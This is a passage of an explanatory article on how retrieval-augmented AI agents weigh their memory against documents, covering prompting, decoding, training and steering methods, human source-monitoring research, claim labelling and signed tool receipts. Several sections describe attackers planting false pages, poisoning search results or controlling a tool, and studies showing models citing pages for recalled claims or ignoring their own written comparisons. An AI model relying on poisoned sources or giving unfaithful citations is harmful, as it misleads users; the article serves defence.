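An agent that has assessed its sources doesn't have to give every passage an equal vote. If the three planted passages have the same owner or contain the same odd phrase, they should count as one, and two independent honest passages would outvote them two to one. If one of the honest passages is the original construction contract from a city archive, the agent could reasonably prefer it to three anonymous pages even without finding a link between those pages. An attacker can make copies look unrelated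 by varying the wording and using different sites, but planting a document in an archive that somebody else controls is much harder.

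## Changing how a model weighs memory against documents

A developer who knows which sources deserve trust still has to get the model to rely on them. The developer can change the prompt, adjust the probabilities from which the model picks each word, train the model further, or alter the calculations inside the network. All four methods can make a model follow documents more or less often. It is much harder to improve the model's ability to tell right documents from wrong ones, which d′ measures.

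### Instructions in the prompt

The simplest method is to tell the model whether to prefer its memory or the documents. In Jeripity Venkata's test, telling GPT-5.5 to use its own knowledge made it reject nearly all the false documents, but it might have rejected true ones just as readily. Basta and colleagues tried an evidence-gated instruction, which mostly made models more reluctant to accept any correction.

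Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, tested a longer prompt they call context-driven decomposition. The model writes the answer that the document supports, then the answer it would give from its own knowledge, and checks whether they differ. If they do, it identifies the claim in the document that causes the conflict and considers whether that claim contradicts established history or science. Then it gives its final answer.

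Their main test set, Epi-Scale, has 2,250 questions, each with a clean document and an altered one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the main model they tested, had also made the alterations by swapping a name, shifting a date, contradicting a statement or adding distracting evidence. With an ordinary prompt, Gemini answered 63.0 percent of questions correctly from altered documents. Decomposition raised this to 78.1 percent. A short instruction to override the document where it conflicted with established facts raised it to 73.5 percent, so much of the gain came from warning the model.

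But decomposition also lowered accuracy on clean documents from 84.9 to 67.2 percent. If right answers from clean documents count as hits and wrong answers from altered ones as false alarms, d′ falls from about 1.4 to 1.2 and c rises from −0.35 to 0.17. The calculation is rough, because some errors have nothing to do with the choice of source, but it suggests that the prompt made Gemini less likely to follow documents in general without making it better at telling clean ones from altered ones. Decomposition raises overall accuracy only if more than about 54 percent of documents are false. If 10 percent are false, it lowers overall accuracy from 83 to 68 percent.

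The loss on clean documents probably comes from Gemini's weak memory of these subjects. Without a document, it answered only 44.7 percent of the questions correctly, so its answer must often have conflicted with the document's correct one, and the prompt encouraged it to take that conflict seriously.

Chen and colleagues also took 500 questions about popular misconceptions, such as whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and supplied only a document stating the misconception. Gemini answered 15 percent correctly with the ordinary prompt and 62 percent with decomposition. Every document was false, so distrusting all documents would also have raised accuracy.

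Three Claude models also scored 2 to 5 points higher on Epi-Scale's altered documents with decomposition. But when Chen and colleagues inserted the sentence "I will trust the context completely, no conflict exists" into the models' written comparisons, the Claude models' accuracy changed little, while Gemini's fell from 78 to 28 percent. The Claude models may therefore not have used their written comparisons to choose their answers.

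### When comparing answers helps

A similar prompt had done better in an earlier study, *To Trust or Not to Trust?* (2024). Huang, Chen and colleagues wanted models to give the right answer whether or not the document is right, a goal they call situated faithfulness. They paired each question with one true and one false document and averaged the model's accuracy on the two. A model that always follows its document scores 50, and one that always ignores it scores the same as it would with no document. Even a model that judges every document correctly can't reach 100, because rejecting a false document doesn't help with a question the model can't answer from memory.

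In the table of these scores, "Best prompt" is the better of two prompts. One warned the model that the document might be wrong, and the other had it compare both answers.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | No document | Best prompt | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.9 | 70.8 | 78.1 | 85.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 51.7 | 59.0 | 69.5 | 79.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 51.0 | 47.4 | 55.7 | 73.7 |

GPT-4o scored 24 points higher than with the ordinary prompt, but only 7 points higher than with no document. The 7-point gain is the fairer measure of the model's judgement, because it could have gained the other 17 points by ignoring every document.

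Some of the improvement came from better distinguishing true documents from false ones. On TriviaQA, a set of fairly easy trivia questions, comparing both answers raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy with false documents from 12 to 71 percent and lowered its accuracy with true ones only from 96 to 92 percent. But comparing answers works only if the model can produce a good answer on its own. Without documents, GPT-4o mini answered 82 percent of the TriviaQA questions correctly but only 20 percent of those from *ClashEval*, where the same prompt raised its accuracy with false documents from 12 to just 17 percent.

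Huang and colleagues also used separate prompts to get the two answers, so the document could not influence what the model recalled. In the decomposition test, Gemini had already seen the document when it wrote its own answer. A developer who wants a fair comparison should get the model's own answer before showing it the document.

For Llama 3 8B, a fixed rule worked better than any of these prompts. Software kept the model's own answer if the model's confidence in it passed a threshold, and otherwise used the document's answer. This scored 58.7. A similar rule based on the model's confidence in the document scored 50.0, the same as always following the document. The first rule also did better than the second with the two GPT-4o models.

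### Adjusting the probabilities

A decoding method is a rule for choosing each next word from the model's probabilities. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding to stop models from ignoring their documents. For each word, the software runs the model twice, with and without the document, and then favours words that the document made more probable:

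p(y) ∝ p(y | document, question)^(1+α) / p(y | question)^α

Here y is a possible next word, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. The symbol ∝ means the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. Setting α to 0 gives ordinary decoding.

Suppose the model gives its remembered answer a probability of 0.9 and the document's answer 0.1 before it sees the document, and 0.5 each afterwards. With α = 1, the document's answer gets 0.5²/0.1 = 2.5 and the remembered answer gets 0.5²/0.9 = 0.28. After scaling these to sum to 1, the document's answer has a probability of 0.9. The formula doesn't take into account whether the document is true, so a false document that shifts the model's probabilities in the same way gets the same boost.

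Shi and colleagues tested the method on NQ-Swap, which replaces the right name in each passage with a random one and counts the random name as the correct answer. LLaMA 30B's score rose from 9.6 to 37.7 percent on these altered passages and from 23.8 to 34.0 percent on the originals. So the method improved accuracy when the documents were true, but it also made the model much more likely to repeat false information. It therefore suits a tool for summarising reports better than an agent that searches the open web.

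Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, rewrote the formula with a single setting, τ (tau):

p(y) ∝ p(y | question)^(1−τ) × p(y | document, question)^τ

With τ at 0, the model uses only its memory. At 1, it reads the document normally, and at 2 the result is the same as context-aware decoding with α = 1. In the example above, τ has the following effect.

| τ | Probability of the document's answer |
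|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 25% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 75% |
| 2 | 90% |

A fixed τ only changes how readily the model switches to a document's answer. When Jiang and colleagues raised it from 0 to 0.75, true documents corrected 71 percent of Llama 3 8B's mistakes, up from 2 percent, but the model kept 18 percent of its right answers when given a false document, down from 92 percent.

### Adaptive decoding

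Several methods vary the strength of the adjustment from word to word. *CoCoA* (2025) gives one reason, which is that a fixed α can over-correct when document and memory already agree. For example, if the model gives an answer a probability of 95 percent without the document and 90 percent with it, α = 1 lowers that probability to 81 percent. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) reports that context-aware decoding did 13.6 percent worse on average than ordinary decoding where there was no conflict, and proposes using ordinary decoding for those cases.

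Adjusting a model's output only when its memory and the document disagree avoids some damage, but it doesn't help the model choose between them. Jiang and colleagues tested context-aware decoding and three adaptive versions on questions that a model could answer correctly, pairing each question with a false document. With every method, the model kept fewer than 3.5 percent of its right answers.

Their own method also uses confidence to decide which way to adjust. If the model is more confident with the document than without it, the software sets τ above 1. If it is less confident, the software sets τ below 1, and moves it further from 1 the more the two sets of probabilities differ. In the worked example, the document lowered the model's highest probability from 0.9 to 0.5. That makes τ about 0.85 and gives the document's answer a probability of 0.42, so the model keeps its own answer.

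The next table shows the percentage of questions that two models answered correctly in each situation.

| Model and method | Document right, memory wrong | Memory right, document wrong | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary | 60 | 5 | 65 |
| Llama 3 8B, context-aware | 22 | 1 | 21 |
| Llama 3 8B, confidence-based | 75 | 33 | 77 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary | 90 | 1 | 86 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, context-aware | 26 | 0 | 36 |
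| Qwen2.5 7B, confidence-based | 86 | 16 | 88 |

The confidence-based method improved discrimination because it preserved many more right answers, with little or no loss of accuracy when the document was right. Context-aware decoding did badly even with true documents because α = 1 distorted the wording. Llama often kept writing after giving the answer, and Qwen cut "Greenland shark" to "Greenland", so their answers no longer matched the reference exactly.

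Even with the confidence-based method, both models gave up most of their right answers. The method also lowered Qwen's accuracy from 60 to 48 percent on Natural Questions, a standard question set with true documents. Confidence is also a poor guide when someone has written a page to persuade. In the worked example, if a false page raised the model's confidence in the page's answer to 95 percent, the software would push the model even further toward that answer.

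All these methods need the model's probabilities with and without the document, which many commercial models don't provide.

### Training on right and wrong documents

Huang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on arguments it had written. When Llama's answer to a question was wrong, they gave it a true document and had it explain why the document was right. Then they told it, falsely, that the document was wrong and had it argue for its own answer. When its answer was right, they did the reverse with a false document. This produced a sound and an unsound argument about each conflict, and further training made the model more likely to produce the sound kind.

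Before training, Llama scored 53.5 when it compared both answers. Training raised the score to 62.4 and made the model better at telling true documents from false ones. On TriviaQA, its accuracy with false documents rose from 34 to 61 percent, while its accuracy with true ones fell only slightly, from 87 to 85 percent.

One question was which city Richard Daley had been mayor of for 21 years. Before training, Llama recalled that Daley had been mayor of Chicago from 1955 to 1976, but still accepted a false document that named Philadelphia, partly because the document was detailed. After training, Llama answered Chicago.

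Search agents are often trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts so that the agent becomes more likely to repeat them. *DeepStress* (2026) reports that the reward for Search-R1, a well-known open search agent, depends on whether the final answer is correct. An agent trained this way gets no reward for declining to answer, so it does best to guess whenever it might be right.

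Some newer rewards also depend on how the agent reached its answer. In *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (2026), the agent earns credit for using what it retrieves and loses credit for guessing from memory. *Search-G1* (2026) rewards an agent for searching when it needs to and basing its answer on what it finds. Both methods probably make agents follow their sources more, but neither can teach an agent to reject false pages unless its training includes some.

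Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *EchoSpec*, did include them. They trained agents to search a copy of Wikipedia that they had altered in five ways:

- They added rewordings of the passage that contained the answer.
- They added copies of a short false claim.
- They added copies of the same claim with the right answer in it.
- They rewrote the original passage to give a different answer, which then counted as correct.
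- They deleted the evidence, so that the agent should decline to answer.

The true and false copies differed only in the answer, so the agent couldn't tell them apart by their style and had to find the original passage. Yang and colleagues first trained it on successful searches by a larger model that had received hints about where to look. Without this stage, the rewards did not make the agent any more resistant to false copies.

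A correct answer then scored 1 if the agent had found the original passage and 0.25 if it had not, with a small bonus for finding relevant pages. Declining scored 1 if the evidence was missing and 0 otherwise. A wrong answer scored −λ. If an agent has the original passage and its answer has probability p of being right, answering scores p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is more than the 0 for declining only if p > λ/(1 + λ). Yang and colleagues set λ at 0.1, which puts the threshold at 9 percent. A developer who wants an agent to decline whenever it is less than 50 percent sure would need a λ of 1.

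The table compares three versions of Qwen2.5 7B. In the first three rows, the collection contains eight copies of a false claim as well as the original passage.

| Result (%) | Before training | Rewarded for correct answers | *EchoSpec* training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches from a right answer to the false one | 59 | 68 | 29 |
| Finds the original passage | 7 | 16 | 26 |
| Answers correctly | 6 | 8 | 17 |
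| Declines when the evidence is missing | 49 | 1 | 38 |

The ordinary reward made the agent easier to mislead, and it almost never declined to answer. *EchoSpec* training halved the share of answers that switched to the false claim, but the agent still answered only 17 percent of the questions correctly. It also declined 28 percent of the time when the evidence was available, so its refusals didn't depend much on whether the answer could be found.

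Most agents went wrong while searching, before they had to weigh anything. False copies filled the top search results, and the agents stopped looking before they found the original passage. Prompts and decoding methods cannot make a model weigh a page it never retrieved. Across the three versions of Qwen that Yang and colleagues examined, agents that found the original passage adopted the false answer 25 to 34 percent of the time, compared with 70 to 85 percent for agents that did not.

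In *EchoSpec* training, the original passage also counts as correct by definition. When Yang and colleagues rewrote the passage to give a false answer, they rewarded the agent for repeating that answer. An agent trained this way should be better at resisting copies of a false claim, but not at noticing that someone has tampered with the original.

### Steering the model from inside

Each layer of a model turns every word of the prompt into a list of numbers called activations. Changing those numbers can change whether the model follows the document or its memory. Earlier methods adjusted attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the prompt to another. Some heads draw mainly on the document and others on memory, so strengthening or weakening one group shifts which source the model follows.

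Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, found a simpler control in models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. They gave each model the same question twice, first alone and then after a false passage. For example, one prompt only asked for the capital of France, and the other first stated that the capital was Lyon. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly without the passage, both as first worded and in four other wordings, but incorrectly with it.

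For each layer, they averaged the activations at the last word of the prompt, separately for the two versions. They chose a layer where the averages pointed in the most different directions, such as layer 10 in Llama 3.1 8B. Subtracting the average with the passage from the average without it gave a list of numbers, v, which they call a direction. To steer the model on a new question, they changed the activations h at that layer and position to

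h′ = h + αv

A positive α makes the model rely more on its memory, and a negative α makes it rely more on the document. Lou and colleagues chose the size of α using a separate set of questions. This α is unrelated to the one in context-aware decoding.

The next table shows the effect on NQ-Swap, where every document is false. The first number in each pair is without steering and the second with it. Answers that contained both names or neither don't count for either side.

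| Model | Gives the remembered answer, when steered toward memory (%) | Gives the document's answer, when steered toward the document (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34 → 57 | 49 → 56 |
| Qwen3 8B | 47 → 55 | 37 → 56 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 33 → 81 | 53 → 65 |
| Mistral 7B | 42 → 59 | 46 → 60 |

JUICE, a method that acts on attention heads, moved Gemma almost as far toward memory, to 78 percent. The direction that Lou and colleagues found with NQ-Swap also shifted Llama's choices on four other sets of factual conflicts, though by only a few points on one of them.

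Steering toward memory made the models more accurate here because the documents were false and the models' remembered answers were correct. If the document were true and the memory wrong, the same steering would preserve the model's mistake. Steering toward documents also makes a model repeat false ones more often. The software adds the same αv in every case, so steering changes how readily the model follows the document but doesn't help it determine whether the document or its memory is correct.

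Lou and colleagues steered models toward the supplied text on several more realistic tasks. One of the largest gains was on a part of the RGB test that supplies false passages and counts the false answer as correct. Llama's score there rose from 62 to 82 percent, which means it was misled more often. On CRAG, which uses passages from real web pages and scores answers against the facts, steering raised Llama's score only from 24 to 26 percent.

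The direction may also have less to do with conflict than its name suggests, because a large part of it seems to represent whether there is a passage at all. Lou and colleagues made two more directions, one by replacing the false passage with a passage that agreed with the model and the other by replacing it with an irrelevant passage. Both were similar to the original direction (cosine similarity of almost 0.9, where 1 means identical) and had much of its effect. On one set of conflicts, Llama gave its remembered answer 16 percent of the time without steering, 87 percent with the original direction, and 73 to 74 percent with the other two.

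Steering can also damage answers when there is no conflict. A model answered every question in four sets correctly when it saw no contradictory passage. Steering it toward memory made 2 to 19 percent of those answers wrong, and steering it toward documents made 8 to 15 percent wrong. An agent should use steering only when its memory and the documents disagree.

Lou and colleagues used one fixed strength for each model and direction, but a developer could set α for each conflict from evidence about the source. An agent could lean toward its memory when an anonymous page contradicts a settled fact, and toward the document when the company's own database gives a newer figure. If the evidence is good, steering would help the agent separate right sources from wrong ones. This approach would need testing on both true and false documents, and it requires access to the model's activations, which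 users of commercial models don't have.

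## Keeping track of where each claim came from

An agent can weigh its memory against a document only if it knows which claims came from each. This gets harder as a task goes on. After an hour, the prompt may contain web pages, tool results, the agent's earlier answers and its notes on all of them, and the same claim may appear in several of these. People also confuse the sources of their memories, and psychologists have learned a good deal about when this happens and what helps.

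### How people work out where a memory came from

Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993) set out the standard account, the source monitoring framework, and the evidence for it in *Source Monitoring*. Under this framework, memories have no label showing where they came from, so people infer the origin from what the memory is like. According to *Monitoring what is real*, the clues include time and place, sensory details such as colour or pitch, meaning and emotion, and traces of the person's own thinking. For example, if you remember how a news story sounded but have no picture of it, you probably heard it on the radio.

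Reality monitoring means working out whether something happened or you only imagined it. Marcia Johnson writes in the Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column* that she began studying it with Carol Raye because people use general knowledge to fill in what they see and read, and she wondered what stops them from making everything up. In 1981, she and Raye proposed that memories of real events usually contain more detail about sensations and the setting, while memories of imagined events contain more about the mental effort that produced them.

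If that is right, people with vivid imaginations should make more mistakes, because what they imagine leaves memories that resemble real ones. *And That's the Way It Was?* (Nuest, 1993) describes a 1979 experiment in which people saw pictures two, five or eight times and also imagined them two, five or eight times, then estimated how often they had seen each one. Good imagers were worse at separating what they had seen from what they had imagined. In another experiment, people imagined some words in their own voice or in someone else's, then tried to pick out the words that the other person had spoken. They did better if they had imagined the words in their own voice.

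### Mistaking a familiar name for a famous one

People can also remember something without remembering where they came across it, and then misjudge what its familiarity means. In *Becoming Famous Without Being Recognized*, Jacoby, Woloshyn and Kelley (1989) had students read aloud a list of names, such as Sebastian Weisdorf, and told them that none of the people were famous. The students then saw these names mixed with new ones, some of them famous, and judged which were famous.

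A student who remembered reading a name on the list could be sure that it wasn't famous. To make remembering harder, some students had to listen to a stream of digits and signal whenever they heard three odd ones in a row. In one experiment they did this while reading the list, and in another while judging the names. The table shows how often students called a non-famous name famous.

| Condition | Names from the list | New names |
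|---|---|---|
| Full attention (first experiment) | 19% | 31% |
| Distracted while reading | 27% | 17% |
| Full attention (second experiment) | 13% | 18% |
| Distracted while judging | 28% | 14% |

Reading a name with full attention made students less likely to call it famous, whereas reading it while distracted made them more likely to. Distraction cut the share of listed names that students later recognised from 63 to 30 percent, but the names apparently became just as familiar as they did with full attention.

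The students who were distracted while reading also called fewer names famous overall, perhaps because they knew they remembered the list poorly. They were about as good as the other group at telling famous names from new non-famous ones (as measured by d′), so they had only become more cautious. Their caution didn't stop names from the list from seeming more famous than new ones.

Jacoby and colleagues compare this to the sleeper effect, in which people discount a message from an unreliable source at first, but it influences them later. One explanation is that they remember the message after they have forgotten who sent it. An agent could make the same mistake if it saved a claim from a dubious website to its notes without recording the website.

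### Asking about the source

A question can plant a false memory. Nuest describes a 1975 experiment by Elizabeth Loftus, who showed people a film of a car accident and asked half of them how fast the car was going when it passed the barn. There was no barn, but a week later those people were more likely than the others to say they had seen one.

In 1989, Lindsay and Johnson found that asking people about the source of a memory can keep them from confusing what they read with what they saw. They showed people a picture and then gave them a text about it. For half of them, the text mentioned objects that weren't in the picture. Some people then took a yes/no test on whether each object had been in the picture. Others had to choose whether it had been in the picture, the text, both or neither. The misleading text caused errors on the yes/no test but not on the source test.

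People who took the yes/no test might have answered yes to objects they knew they had only read about. Lindsay and Johnson therefore ran a second experiment that asked whether people remembered seeing each object, and got the same result. Nuest suspected that the benefit of asking about the source would disappear with time and repeated the experiment with a week's delay. Asking still prevented the errors.

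### Mistaking what you can look up for what you know

In nine experiments published in 2015, Fisher, Goddu and Keil found that searching online can lead people to count information from the internet as their own knowledge.

*Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) reports four experiments that replicated the effect. People who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain things higher than people who read the same explanations without searching. Since both groups read the same explanations, learning from them can't account for the difference. *The Psychologist* reports similar results from eight studies by Adrian Ward, in which people who had used a search engine sometimes couldn't tell which knowledge was their own and were overconfident about how much they would remember later.

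Evidence for some related effects is weaker. *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”* is a replication study of the claim that hard trivia questions make people think of the internet. It also describes an influential set of experiments in which people who expected to have future access to information remembered less of it but more about where to find it.

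### Can models recognise their own words?

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) reports a test designed for people and adapted for six open models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families. In half the trials, the model received two words and had to repeat the second, while in the other half it received only the first and had to produce a second. Later, it had to identify whether each second word had been supplied or was its own.

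When asked immediately after a word whether they had produced it or been given it, all six models recognised their own words 100 percent of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the word was still in the prompt and some models also claimed supplied words. In one version of the test, Gemma 3 12B correctly identified only 48 percent of supplied words and claimed the rest as its own. Llama 3.3 70B could tell them apart, identifying at least 94 percent of supplied words and all of its own.

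Models were much more likely to label a supplied word as their own if they had miscopied it. In a sense the label was correct, because the word they wrote was not the one supplied. The miscopying was the more serious error, because an agent that misquotes a page has a false claim in its record before anyone asks where the claim came from.

In a second experiment, each model worked through 10 or 20 word pairs in one conversation before being asked where the words came from. Without feedback, the models correctly identified the source of 76 percent of the supplied words but only 38 percent of their own. Guessing would have scored 50 percent on both. The models mostly attributed words to the user, whoever had produced them. If a claim of authorship counts as a hit when the word was the model's own and a false alarm when it was supplied, the combined rates give a d′ of only about 0.4.

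The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. Most had a d′ near zero, but Llama 3.3 70B scored 2.0 with 10 pairs and 1.6 with 20. One version of Gemma 3 27B attributed all of its own words to the user in 376 of 400 runs. Across the models, confidence did not predict which answers were right. In similar tests, people also tend to attribute words they imagined to an outside source, but they usually score well above chance.

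Telling the models after each answer whether they were right had mixed effects. Average accuracy was 57 percent for both kinds of word. Llama 3.3 70B improved slightly with 10 pairs, to a d′ of 2.3, but became more confident when wrong than when right. Gemma 3 12B started answering wrongly more often than chance, with a d′ of about −0.95, as if it had swapped the two labels.

Ranjan and colleagues left the context length, the amount of text a model can process at once, at the software's default. If a conversation exceeded that limit, the software may have dropped the early turns, leaving the model to guess about words it could no longer see. The experiment also used single words and fairly small models, so it doesn't show how often a leading agent would confuse its own claims with a web page's. It does suggest recording a claim's source when the agent makes the claim, rather than asking the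 agent for it later.

### Where the comparison with people holds

A model's weights resemble a human memory that has lost most of the clues to its source. Training keeps no record of sources, so a model can only infer where it probably learned something, for example that a drug dose came from a reference book. It may also easily recall a false claim that was copied across hundreds of pages, though the copies don't make the claim any better supported.

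People can sometimes recall when or where they learned something. Asking about the source helped in Lindsay and Johnson's experiment because people still had clues that the yes/no test didn't prompt them to use. A model has no memory of reading its training texts, so asking where it learned a fact may only produce a plausible name, and nobody can identify the actual source.

The comparison with human memory fails for text in the prompt. People can't reread yesterday's conversation, but an agent's software can search the whole transcript for a word and find who wrote it first. In the second experiment, the models didn't have to infer anything as long as the early turns were available, and a short program could have answered every question correctly. Developers should save the transcript and have software search it instead of relying on the model to remember where a claim came from.

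Someone who has searched the web may take credit for what they found, while an agent may make the opposite mistake of citing a page for something it remembered.

### Citing a page for something the model recalled

A citation can be wrong because the page doesn't support the claim, as with the article that Copilot cited when it named the wrong pope. It can also be unfaithful, meaning that the model didn't get the claim from the cited page, even if the page supports it.

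Suppose an agent recalls that a bridge opened in 1931. One of the pages in its prompt gives the same year, so the agent cites that page. A reader who follows the link finds the year and is satisfied. But if the page had given 1932, the agent might have written 1931 and cited the page anyway.

An unfaithful citation does little harm when the page is accurate and supports the claim. But a developer who sees hundreds of correct citations may conclude that the agent reads its sources carefully. If it has mostly been answering from memory, it may do much worse on subjects it can't remember, such as events after its training cutoff.

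To test whether an agent took a year from the page it cites or from memory, a developer can change the year on the page and ask again. If the agent repeats the old year and still cites the page, it probably didn't rely on the page the first time. Deleting the page is a weaker test, because an agent that took the year from the page might still be able to answer from memory. The developer should repeat either test several times, since a model's answers vary. Even then, changing the page makes it contradict the agent's memory, and the agent may treat such a page differently from one that agrees.

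A model's own account of what it used is not good enough evidence of where a claim came from. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 mixed its memory with the passage even when told to use only one. Augenstein's group found that methods for tracing an answer to its origin give conflicting results.

A more practical approach is to have the agent copy the relevant sentence from the page before it writes the claim. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, conflicts affected every task except copying, which they hardly affected. Software can check that the copied sentence is on the page, but someone still has to check that the claim follows from that sentence.

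### When an agent's notes come back as evidence

*Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* tested what happens when a note that an agent saved in an earlier session contradicts a skill file, which contains a developer's instructions for a particular kind of task. In one scenario, the agent has to install an application, and a saved note names an old server while the skill file names a new one. Both texts appear in the same part of the prompt, and nothing there indicates which should take precedence.

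In 1,383 runs, three open models did not consistently follow either kind of text. Moving the skill file closer to the user's request made the models more likely to follow it when the conflict was about facts or procedures, although its position had nothing to do with whether it was up to date. In 89 percent of runs, the model didn't mention the contradiction. The benchmark treats both texts as equally legitimate, so it measures which one the models follow, not how often the models are wrong.

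The developer could tell the model which text takes precedence. When the benchmark included an instruction to prioritize the skill file, the two stronger models followed the file more often, but still did not follow it in 3 to 10 percent of cases. The smallest model became less likely to follow the file on facts and procedures.

A note can also make one piece of evidence look like two. Suppose an agent reads on an anonymous page that a company is about to close, and saves the claim without its source. A week later, it finds the same page again. The page seems to confirm the note, but the note came from that page. An attacker who gets a false claim into an agent's notes can benefit long after the original page has disappeared, because the agent may still treat the note as separate evidence.

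Notes about rejected claims carry a similar risk. "One forum post claims the company is closing, but I found no evidence" is a useful note. If a later summary shortens it to "company reportedly closing", the summary leaves out the agent's doubts and makes the claim look supported.

### Labelling claims when the agent makes them

To prevent these mistakes, the agent should label each claim immediately after writing it. Four labels cover most cases, and each needs supporting information to be useful later.

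| Label | What to keep with the claim | How to check it later |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled | The model's name, its cutoff and the date of the answer | Look the claim up |
| Retrieved | The page's address, its date and the exact passage | Compare the claim with the passage |
| Calculated | The numbers and the formula or code | Run the calculation again |
| Inferred | The claims that the conclusion rests on | Check those claims, then the reasoning |

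A calculated or inferred claim also needs the labels of the claims it is based on. If an agent recalls that a firm has 400 employees and retrieves its wage bill of £20 million, it can calculate an average wage of £50,000. The arithmetic is right, but the result is no more reliable than the recalled number. Labelling it only as "calculated" would make it look more reliable than it is.

Software should assign as many of these labels as possible. It can record which pages the agent opened and which programs the agent ran, so it can reject a "retrieved" label that has no matching page. It can't determine whether a sentence without a source was recalled or inferred, so it has to rely on the model for that label.

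When the agent loads its notes, the prompt should identify them as notes and include the original labels. A page and a note based on it should count as one source. If the agent later looks up a recalled claim, it should add the new source and keep the original label to show that it recalled the claim before checking it.

### Receipts for tool calls

Labels are more reliable if a program can compare them with a record that the model can't change. Basu (2026) built a system that does this in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*. The software around the model runs each tool and writes a receipt with the tool's name, the time, the number of results, key facts from the output, and digital fingerprints of the input and output. It also adds a signature, a code computed from the receipt's contents and a secret key. The model doesn't have the key, so it can't forge a receipt for a search that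 never happened.

The model receives the tool's output and the receipt's ID number. It writes its answer, labels each claim by type and names the receipt that supports it. A program compares the answer with the receipts. If the model reports five emails from Alice and the receipt records three, the program flags the claim. If the model reports finding no emails, the receipt must show zero results. For a claim like "Alice seems worried", the program can check only that the emails exist, so it marks the claim as an inference.

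Basu adapted the labels from Nyāya, a school of Indian philosophy that classifies the sources of knowledge. The labels cover direct tool output, inference, comparison, outside testimony and the absence of something, plus "ungrounded" for claims without evidence. Claims the model only recalls are labeled ungrounded, but they aren't necessarily wrong. In Basu's test, 71 percent of ungrounded claims were correct.

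The test used 1,800 scripted scenarios in four languages. Basu planted an error in 1,200 of them, such as a wrong count or a search that never happened. The system caught 91 percent of these errors and raised false alarms on 4 percent of the other scenarios. A common alternative, comparing each claim's meaning with the tool's output, caught 52 percent and raised false alarms on 18 percent.

The system caught 94 percent of invented tool calls but only 78 percent of citations to pages the agent had never opened. The six types of error were equally common, and their detection rates average 87 percent, so the overall figure of 91 percent looks slightly too high.

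In practice, a much larger share of the warnings would be false than in the test, where two thirds of the answers contained errors. Suppose only 50 of an agent's 1,000 answers contain an error. The system would flag about 46 of those, but also 38 of the 950 error-free answers, so almost half of its warnings would be false. Real errors may also be harder to detect than planted ones, for example if the model paraphrases an email in a subtly misleading way.

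The system depends partly on the model labeling its answers correctly. About 92 percent of answers from Claude models included the labels, compared with 85 percent from open models, and the system treated any answer without them as ungrounded. A model could also mislabel an inference as tool output. The program can still catch invented calls and wrong counts without the labels, because it checks calls and counts against the receipts.

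The signature in Basu's design covers the fingerprints of the input and output but not the number of results or the key facts, although the program uses those last two to check claims. A developer who copies the design should sign the number of results and the key facts too.

A receipt shows what a tool returned, but not whether it was true. If a database gives the wrong stock level, the model can report it accurately and pass every check. Answers with the system's highest rating were correct 98.7 percent of the time, and most of the errors came from incorrect tool data. An attacker who controls a tool could therefore get false claims marked as fully verified.

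### One false claim through three summaries

Suppose a town council's agent is preparing a report on flood defences in 2026. It retrieves a site survey that gives a pump's capacity but not its age. The agent misremembers the pump as dating from 1974, when the correct year is 1994. The table shows what happens to this mistake over three summaries.

| Stage | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
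| Original note | The pump dates from 1974 and moves 400 litres a second. | The pump dates from 1974 (recalled, unchecked) and moves 400 litres a second (site survey, page 3). |
| First summary | According to the site survey, the pump dates from 1974 and moves 400 litres a second. | Pump: 1974 (recalled, unchecked), 400 litres a second (site survey, page 3). |
| Second summary | The survey found that the pump is more than 50 years old. | The pump is more than 50 years old if the recalled date is right (calculated, date unchecked). |
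| Third summary | The pump is past its 40-year working life and needs replacing. | The pump may be past its 40-year working life (inferred from a recalled date). Check the date before deciding. |

Without labels, the mistake occurs in the first summary, which extends the citation from the pump's capacity to its age. The next two steps are reasonable if 1974 is right. By the end, the summary no longer mentions the year, so a councillor reading it has no obvious reason to question the date.

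Suppose the agent then finds the original invoice, dated 1994. The unlabelled note and the first two summaries all give 1974. In the earlier calculation, a memory that is right 80 percent of the time had a weight of 16, and a page that is right 90 percent of the time had a weight of 36. If the agent mistakes its three texts for independent sources, it multiplies three 16s to get 4,096, and it will be about 99 percent sure that the invoice is wrong. If the texts were labelled, the agent could see that all three came from one recalled date, so it would compare 16 with 36 and trust the invoice.

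The labels show the agent which part of the report to look up, although they don't correct the date. They help only if every summary keeps them, and a model may drop them to save space. If each summary keeps a label 70 percent of the time, only about a third of the labels will remain after three summaries.

A developer can avoid this by storing each claim once, with its label and a number, and having summaries refer to the claim by that number. The software can then display the current label wherever the claim appears. When the agent finds the invoice and corrects the pump's date, the software can list every summary that relied on the 1974 date, including the one that recommends a new pump.

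## Checking a claim, holding back, and reporting disagreement

When a claim has a label such as "recalled, unchecked", the agent still has to choose how to check it. The best checks depend least on trusting any source, because a second page may repeat the mistake the agent is trying to catch.

### Kinds of check

The table lists four checks, starting with the one that relies least on testimony.

| Check | Example | What can still go wrong |
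|---|---|---|
| Run or calculate it | Call a function and look at the output | The tool is faulty, or the test differs from real use |
| Open the first-hand record | Read the court's ruling instead of a blog post about it | The record is forged, mistaken or out of date |
| Find an independent source | Compare a factory's emissions report with satellite measurements | The two sources share an origin after all |
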